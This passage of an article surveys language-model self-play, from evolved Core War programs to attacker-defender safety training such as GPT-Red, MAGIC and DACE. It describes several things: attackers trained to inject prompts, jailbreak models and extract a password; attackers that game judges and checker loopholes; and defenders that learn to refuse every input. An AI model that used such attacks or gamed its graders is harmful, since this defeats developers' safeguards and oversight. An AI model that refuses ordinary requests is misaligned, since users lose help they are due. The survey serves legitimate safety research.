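1. Pick a warrior from the grid at random.
2. Ask the language model to modify it in a way that might improve it.
3. Run the new version in 20 battles with random starting positions.
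4. Put it in the matching cell if that cell is empty or its current occupant scored lower.

Unlike the code-writing oracles for PSRO, the model doesn't get its opponents' source code. The search improves by keeping the changes that happen to work.

When Kumar and colleagues replaced the grid with a single cell, so that only the best warrior survived, performance dropped significantly, especially in later rounds. Most small changes to a Redcode program break it, so a search that keeps only the current best easily gets stuck, and a mediocre warrior with unusual behaviour may be a better starting point.

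### Specialists against single opponents

As a baseline, Kumar and colleagues ran a single round against each of 294 human programs, with 1,000 search steps per run. Of the human programs, 89.1% lost to at least one of the resulting warriors, and 96.3% (283) lost to or tied with at least one. But each warrior beat or tied only 27.9% of the human programs on average.

Without evolution, a warrior that the model wrote in one attempt beat 1.7% of the human programs, so the model was probably not reproducing strong warriors from its training data. Eight such warriors beat 22.1% between them.

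Part of the gap between 96.3% and 27.9% comes from counting many warriors together. If every warrior had an independent 27.9% chance of at least tying with each human program, any 15 warriors would together beat or tie about 99% of the programs. The real results aren't independent, because some programs are much harder to beat than others, but nearly 300 warriors could still cover most opponents without much specialisation. The individual figure is better evidence that the warriors were narrow, since after 1,000 steps of practice against one opponent, the average warrior still lost to about 72% of the human programs.

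The joint result is more useful as evidence about the human-written programs. Nearly nine in ten of them lost to at least one program produced by a search that used little compute, even though the programs that beat them were mostly weak.

### Generality over many rounds

Kumar and colleagues then ran DRQ for multiple rounds, starting from 96 different human programs. They measured each champion's generality, the share of 317 human programs, used only for testing, that it beat or tied in one-on-one battles. Average generality rose from round to round. One champion beat 254 of the 317 and tied 14, but it isn't typical, because they picked it as an example of a strong warrior.

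Generality rose even when each new warrior trained against only the latest champion. This is surprising for naive self-play in a game with a well-known cycle, but earlier champions still influenced the search, because each round's grid started with all of them. Later warriors also came after more total search, so some of the improvement might have occurred against a fixed opponent given the same amount of search. The single-opponent runs stopped after 1,000 steps, which is too few to test this.

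Warriors from the 96 runs also came to behave more alike. Kumar and colleagues described each warrior's behaviour by its scores against the human programs. These scores grew more similar across runs and changed less from one round to the next within each run. The source code did not converge, at least as measured by a text embedding, which represents similar texts by similar lists of numbers. Sakana AI compares this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

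"Behaviour" here means a program's results rather than its tactics, so a bomber and a replicator that beat the same opponents by the same margins would count as identical. The convergence is weak. It appears in averages over many runs but not in every run, and the fitted curves imply that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds.

The slowdown within each run comes partly from the method. Each new champion makes up a smaller share of the opposition, from half when the second is added to a tenth when the tenth is added. This doesn't explain why separate runs became more similar to each other, a result Kumar and colleagues call largely unexpected. One possible cause is that every run used the same language model, which may have favoured the same kinds of solution. Another is that starting many processes seems to help in Core War, whatever the opponent.

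### How history length affects cycles

To measure cycling, Kumar and colleagues counted trios of champions in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A in one-on-one battles. Evolving each new program against the last ten champions instead of only the last one reduced the number of these cycles by 77%.

The method should produce a large reduction in cycles if its search works. Every cycle of three contains at least one older warrior that beats a newer one, and training against ten past champions selects directly against such losses. But the result wasn't guaranteed, because the warriors trained in group battles, and a warrior can do well in a group without beating every member individually. Kumar and colleagues changed only the history length, so the experiment cleanly measures how much a longer history helps.

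This result is weaker evidence about performance against opponents outside the run. Generality rose at every history length, so reducing cycles among the champions is separate from improving results against unfamiliar opponents. A history of ten champions may also have been too short to prevent all cycling. The full runs produced 1,920 grids, or 20 for each of the 96 starting programs. If each grid represents one round, the earliest champions had dropped out of the history by the second half of a run, and their strategies could have become effective again.

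### Human programs as a test

The 317 human programs are a much better test than a warrior's own ancestors, but they are a small fraction of the programs people have written, and an even smaller fraction of all possible programs. Generality also gives every program equal weight, so a replicator would look strong if the test set contained many bombers.

Hobbyists have tried a scoring system that avoids this problem. In a 2025 contest for very short warriors, described in Core War UK's *What is Core War?*, the organiser scored entries against a Nash equilibrium and then calculated a new one, much like an update of Nash memory. Under such a system, beating many similar programs adds little to an entry's score if those programs have little weight in the equilibrium.

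A more direct test of robustness would be to run the single-opponent search against DRQ's final champions, much as researchers trained adversaries against KataGo, but Kumar and colleagues did not report doing this. They also didn't compare their warriors with those from earlier evolutionary programs that didn't use language models, so it is hard to say how much the language model contributed.

The model they used, GPT-4.1 mini, was small, although larger models brought no significant improvement in their preliminary experiments. Donaghy and Rastogi (2026), in *DEI*, reran the DRQ code with four newer models. They also tried teams of four searches that shared their champions, both as opponents and as material for further changes. Some teams used four copies of one model and others used all four models. The total number of calls to language models was about the same in every case. The table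 shows the average peak generality of each model's champions:

| Model | One search | Team of four copies | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.5% | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 75.0% | 72.5% | 76.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0% | 70.0% | 76.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.0% | 53.8% | 70.0% |

Each model did best in the mixed team, even though it made only a quarter of the calls there. The mixed teams filled 80.6% of the grid's cells, compared with 63.0% for single searches and 59.0% for teams of copies. This fits the idea that a single model repeatedly fails to produce the same strategies, and that testing against its own past champions can't reveal them.

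But the evidence is weak. The averages and their spread seem to come from at most a few runs on about 20 test programs, so many of the differences could be due to chance. It is also unclear whether the teams gained from facing unfamiliar opponents or from borrowing their code.

### Foundation Model Self-Play

Dharna, Lu and Clune (2025), in *Foundation Model Self-Play*, had already used language models to write both sides' programs in two-sided games. They compared three methods:

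- **Vanilla self-play** keeps one program per side and asks the model to improve each in turn, based on its result against the other.
- **Novelty search** keeps every program that the model judges to be new, however badly it performs.
- **Quality-diversity self-play** also keeps new programs, but when a program resembles an existing one, it keeps whichever performs better.

The third method serves much the same purpose as DRQ's grid, but the experimenters don't have to choose dimensions. It uses text embeddings to find programs similar to a new one, then prompts the language model to judge whether the new program is really different. As a baseline, Dharna and colleagues had the model repeatedly rewrite a program without giving it any results.

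The first game was Car Tag, in which a fast pursuer that can't turn sharply chases a slower, more agile evader. Each method produced 250 programs per side. The best pursuers matched or beat the human-designed ones, and the best evaders from vanilla and quality-diversity self-play matched the strongest human-designed evader. But the differences between the methods' best programs were not statistically significant, and even the baseline produced a good pursuer. Dharna and colleagues suspect that the model had already learned many suitable control methods from textbooks and public code.

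The second game, Gandalf, left less room for that explanation. An attacking program tries to get a secret password out of a language model. Levels 1 and 2 have no filters, levels 3 and 4 check the model's replies, levels 5 and 6 check the incoming requests, and level 7 combines all four checks. The table shows how often the attackers succeeded, as the median of four runs:

| | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 | Level 7 |
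|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity | 100% | 70% | 70% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Novelty search | 100% | 25% | 80% | 100% | 75% | 0% |
| Vanilla | 100% | 70% | 60% | 95% | 60% | 0% |
| Baseline | 100% | 15% | 15% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Feedback clearly mattered, since the baseline never got past level 4. But the attackers were specialists, like the Core War programs that evolved against single opponents. Those that got past the checks on replies tended to fail the checks on requests, and vice versa. Together they beat six levels, but none could pass all four checks at once, so none beat level 7.

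Dharna and colleagues then had the same methods write new defences, which still had to allow answers to harmless questions. They tested the defences against 18 of the successful attackers. Within ten attempts, every method, including the baseline, had produced defences that stopped all 18. Dharna and colleagues conclude that automated self-play would probably close weaknesses as soon as it found them.

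That conclusion goes beyond the experiment, because the 18 attackers couldn't adapt to the new defences. KataGo's defence against the cyclic attack also looked strong against the original adversary until researchers trained that adversary further.

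## Attackers and defenders in language-model safety training

AI developers now run contests between attackers and defenders while training their models. Searching for a model's weaknesses is called red-teaming. Two kinds of attack matter most here. In a prompt injection, something the model reads while working, such as an email or a web page, contains instructions the user never gave. A jailbreak tries to get help the developer has forbidden. A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks can learn to resist those but stay vulnerable to others, so developers have turned to attackers that learn.

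The largest published example is OpenAI's GPT-Red, from July 2026. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report that training it took roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent production model.

### The training game

GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5. Each training game has five steps:

1. Choose a task, such as answering a question with a web search, and one of several defenders to carry it out.
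2. Give the attacker a harmful goal and one place where it may change what the defender reads, such as a single search result.
3. Let the attacker try out drafts on the defender, then submit a final version.
4. Check that the attack obeys the rules. If it doesn't, the attacker earns nothing.
5. Let the defender continue its task with the attack in place, then score and update both sides.

The attacker is usually rewarded for achieving its goal, while the defender is rewarded for both resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. A defender rewarded only for resisting could learn to abandon any task that looked suspicious.

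Without the validity check, an attacker could win by changing things that a real attacker couldn't reach, such as the search tool itself. The check uses both ordinary code and language models.

### Progress against earlier opponents

To study how the two sides develop, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments in which the attacker tried to make a defender break rules set by its developer. The attacker's success rate repeatedly rose when it found a strategy and fell as the defender learned to resist it, after which the attacker switched to another. The attacks became more complex over time.

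Cycling could also cause a rise and fall like this, so they tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages, much as Cliff and Miller did with pursuers and evaders. Later attackers were almost uniformly better against every defender. This is good evidence that the attacker didn't forget, though it comes from one type of task and covers only defenders from the same run.

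The defenders' robustness on separate tests also rose fairly steadily, and those trained against a learning attacker ended up more robust than those trained against a fixed one.

With a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When only the attacker was trained, it similarly did well against its training opponent but worse against others. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against many defenders with different strengths, which rewarded it for working out each one's weaknesses.

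As a demonstration, they trained an early version against nine frozen defenders and replayed the attacks found for each one against the other eight. The attacks often failed there, which they take as a sign that the attacker had tailored them to each defender. But an untailored attack may also beat a weak defender and fail against a stronger one. They don't report numbers comparing the variety of attacks found with one defender and with many, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

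### How robust GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and earlier versions of GPT-Red had contributed to OpenAI's models since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues then tested GPT-Red against several models in scenarios from a 2025 public competition, which neither GPT-Red nor the models had trained on. GPT-Red's success rate fell with each new model and was below 4% for GPT-5.6. The test left out the extra safeguards around deployed models, so a real attacker would face more obstacles.

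GPT-5.6 did worse on harder held-out sets, resisting from just over 50% to 89% of attacks. These sets included the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks, where GPT-5.6 had trained only on the weaker half, and attacks on coding with software tools, a field left out of its robustness training. Selecting strong attacks makes the test harder than everyday use, but real attackers also select their strongest attacks.

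An attacker who keeps trying can have good odds of success even when each attempt is unlikely to work. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 78%. The true figure could be much lower because real attempts are not independent: some scenarios may be nearly impossible to attack and others easy.

A harder test would be to train the attacker further against GPT-5.6, which is how researchers broke KataGo's defences. GPT-Red could revise its attacks after seeing how GPT-5.6 responded, but it had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, and they write that "robustness remains far from solved".

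### Measuring collapse and forgetting

Academic groups work with much smaller models but have measured the failures more directly. In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) treat jailbreaking as a two-move game in which the attacker rewrites a request and the defender replies. They prove that if every prompt has a safe reply, such as a refusal, a defender at equilibrium always replies safely.

That guarantee assumes that training has reached an equilibrium at which the defender has a best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. Since nobody can compute such an equilibrium for a language model, MAGIC freezes one side while the other improves, then swaps them. This is close to naive self-play with two roles, so it has no general protection against cycling.

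*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that this kind of training suffers from both attack collapse and defender forgetting. The paper sorts attacks into a grid of 120 cells, one for each combination of 12 kinds of harm and 10 styles. To measure collapse, it divides the entropy of the attacks across the grid by the maximum possible entropy. The result is 1 if the attacks are spread evenly over all 120 cells, 0.48 if they are spread evenly over ten, and 0 if they all fall in one. The paper counts an attacker as collapsed if the result is below a chosen threshold.

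DACE adds a remedy for each failure. The attacker earns a bonus for using neglected cells, with the full bonus for the emptiest one. The defender also trains on a replay pool, an archive of attacks that have worked before. For each stored attack, the pool keeps a tally of successes *s* and failures *f*, and estimates its chance of working as

(1 + *s*)/(2 + *s* + *f*)

An attack with one success and no failures gets an estimate of 0.67, and one with nine successes and one failure gets 0.83. The tallies shrink by 10% each round because old results are less informative about a defender that has since changed. Sampling from the pool favours attacks with high estimates but sometimes selects uncertain ones to retest them.

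Yu and colleagues removed each remedy in turn. In the table, the last two columns show how often attacks stored at two points in a run still worked against that run's final defender:

| | Grid cells covered by the end | Attacks from around step 100 | Attacks from around step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full DACE** | 100% | 7.3% | 8.1% |
| **Without the variety bonus** | 34.7% | 9.4% | 11.7% |
| **Without the replay pool** | 99.1% | 24.5% | 12.8% |

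Without the pool, older attacks worked about twice as often as newer ones, which is what forgetting would produce. With the pool, an attack's age made little difference. Forgetting still appeared with the variety bonus, and the attacks still lost variety with the pool, so neither remedy can replace the other. But each row comes from a single run, and the stored attacks differ between runs.

This experiment is more convincing than the accompanying formal definition of forgetting. Yu and colleagues say a defender has forgotten only if old attacks work more often than they did when they first succeeded. Suppose an attack works 60% of the time at first, 5% after the defender learns to resist it, and 50% later. The defender has lost most of what it learned, but by this definition it has forgotten nothing because 50% is below 60%.

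The comparison with MAGIC is also mixed. Late in training, DACE's attacks covered 88% of the grid and MAGIC's covered 46%. But entropy, the measure Yu and colleagues use to define collapse, was almost the same, at 0.72 for DACE and 0.71 for MAGIC. DACE's attacker rarely used most of the extra cells it reached.

Tests of MAGIC's attacker on four models it had not encountered in training give stronger evidence of a problem. An untrained attacker succeeded 33% of the time. MAGIC's attacker reached 44% after 150 training steps but fell to 14% after 300, below the untrained attacker's rate. DACE's attacker rose from 63% to 68% over the same period.

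In every round of DACE, the attacker beat that round's defender only 1.6% to 3.4% of the time, even though both sides kept improving against fixed opponents. This is the Red Queen effect again, so a low success rate in training doesn't imply a weak attacker.

The defenders' gains shrank as the tests moved further from training. These are success rates against Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, before and after each kind of training:

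| Attack | Original model | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from WildJailbreak, the collection that supplied training requests | 70.1% | 19.8% | 6.8% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, an unfamiliar automated attacker | 75.0% | 54.7% | 42.8% |
| X-Teaming, which attacks over several turns of conversation | 94.9% | 85.4% | 79.1% |

The last row counts a success if any of ten strategies works, which raises the figures. Even so, a defender that resists 93% of one set of attacks can lose most of the time to a persistent attacker of another kind.

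### Why attackers settle on one approach

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft also found that attacks became less varied during training (*Learning to Attack and Defend*, 2026). They used GRPO, a learning method that has the attacker make several attempts at the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Once one approach works reliably, the reward does not encourage the attacker to look for another.

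Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two methods that keep the attacker's choice of words more random. One made the wording somewhat more varied but cut the attacker's success rate from 84% to 73%. The other had little effect on either. With both methods, the attacker kept using a narrow set of approaches, because it could phrase the same idea in countless ways. They conclude that training has to reward new strategies directly, as DACE does with its bonus.

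This comparison used a fixed defender, so attacks can narrow even when only the attacker is learning. Training both sides together can still make the consequences worse, because the defender learns only from the attacks it receives. Attacks from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, succeeded against Bullwinkel and colleagues' best defender 4.7% of the time, but older jailbreaks written by people succeeded 24% of the time. They suggest that narrow training attacks may explain the gap.

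They also ran into disengagement. When both sides started untrained, the defender dominated because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones. If every attack in a group fails equally, all the scores match the group average and GRPO gives the attacker no learning signal. Training the attacker alone first gave the defender stronger attacks to learn from. This imbalance is the reverse of the one in Hillis's sorting networks, where the side that looked for failures had the easier job.

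### When the judge is wrong

The rules of Go and chess determine who won, but most safety games use another language model as a judge to classify replies as harmful or not. An attacker can therefore learn to exploit the judge instead of the defender.

In *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe developing a system called EvoSafety. When they rewarded the attacker only for the judge's verdict, its reward kept rising while its prompts drifted away from the harmful requests they were supposed to carry. One prompt contained only instructions about how to format the answer. The judge still gave high scores, although the attacker had not obtained the forbidden help.

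Their fix rewards the attacker only if its prompt is similar enough in meaning to the original request. The similarity score is only a rough proxy for whether the defender's reply serves the harmful request, so the attacker could learn to exploit it too.

EvoSafety's defender had its own shortcut, which was to give the same refusal to every input. Zhang and colleagues countered this by mixing in harmless questions and rewarding correct answers. The questions were school mathematics problems, which are easy to tell apart from dangerous requests, so they give the defender little practice with harmless questions that sound dangerous.

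Even exact rules can have gaps. In one of OpenAI's games, the defender had to avoid symbols and pictograms, but the checking code also counted Chinese characters as violations, so the attacker could win by asking for a reply in Chinese. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited ambiguous cases like this. A defender trained on many such games might learn to refuse reasonable requests.

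The form of the judgement matters as well. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, had their judge compare two replies and pick the better one, because language models are often inconsistent when they score a single reply. They then changed one part of their method at a time, with these effects on how often attacks succeeded:

| | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Older human-written jailbreaks |
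|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| **Attacker doesn't learn to attack better** | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| **Judge scores one reply at a time** | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| **Latest models play the training games** | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

With the judge that scored single replies, both players' rewards looked better during training, even though the finished defender was much less safe. The two judges' scores aren't directly comparable, but the result shows that a rising reward can be weak evidence of safety.

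The change in the last row had the largest effect. In the full method, a running average of each model's recent versions plays the training games. Paulus and colleagues think this stops the players from overreacting to each other's latest changes. Similar averages also steadied self-play in some of the small games that Savcı and Maidment and colleagues studied.

### Games that are not zero-sum

MAGIC's attacker gains exactly what its defender loses, apart from a small reward for correct formatting. Paulus and colleagues argue that a zero-sum game is wrong for safety training. If the attacker makes the defender produce gibberish, the defender has failed, because gibberish is neither a useful answer nor a good refusal of a harmful request. The attacker would therefore win, and could keep winning this way without ever finding a real safety problem.

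Their attacker has a more specific aim, which is to make the defender comply when the original request is harmful and refuse when it is harmless. Gibberish does neither, so the attacker has to make harmful requests look harmless or harmless ones look harmful. Telling these apart is what the defender needs to learn.

Giving the attacker and defender rewards that aren't exact opposites weakens the guarantee, because the protection offered by equilibrium play depends on the game being zero-sum, where an opponent can hurt the player only by helping itself. In other games, an equilibrium shows only that neither side can increase its own reward by changing its strategy. Someone who wants to disrupt a service might be satisfied with provoking gibberish, which a defender trained this way would have had little practice resisting. GPT-Red's unequal rewards raise the same issue, since the attacker earns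 nothing for derailing the user's task if it doesn't achieve its own goal.

### Estimating the worst case

Exploitability also loses its exact meaning when the attacker's and defender's rewards don't sum to zero. The nearest equivalent is the success rate of the best possible attacker with a stated goal. Nobody can calculate this rate for a language model, because the attacker can write almost anything and the defender may face new tools and tasks after release. Each trained attacker gives only an estimate of it, as in large games such as StarCraft.

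A win in those games proves that a weakness exists, but a recorded win in safety training may be a grading error. When OpenAI replayed the human-written attacks from the 2025 competition against GPT-5.6, the grader recorded one success, but a human inspection found that the defender had resisted. Wallace and colleagues also note that errors in labels and rewards can keep any model from reaching a perfect score on some tests. Checking the recorded successes by hand can remove false alarms, but it does not catch harmful replies that the grader has passed as safe.
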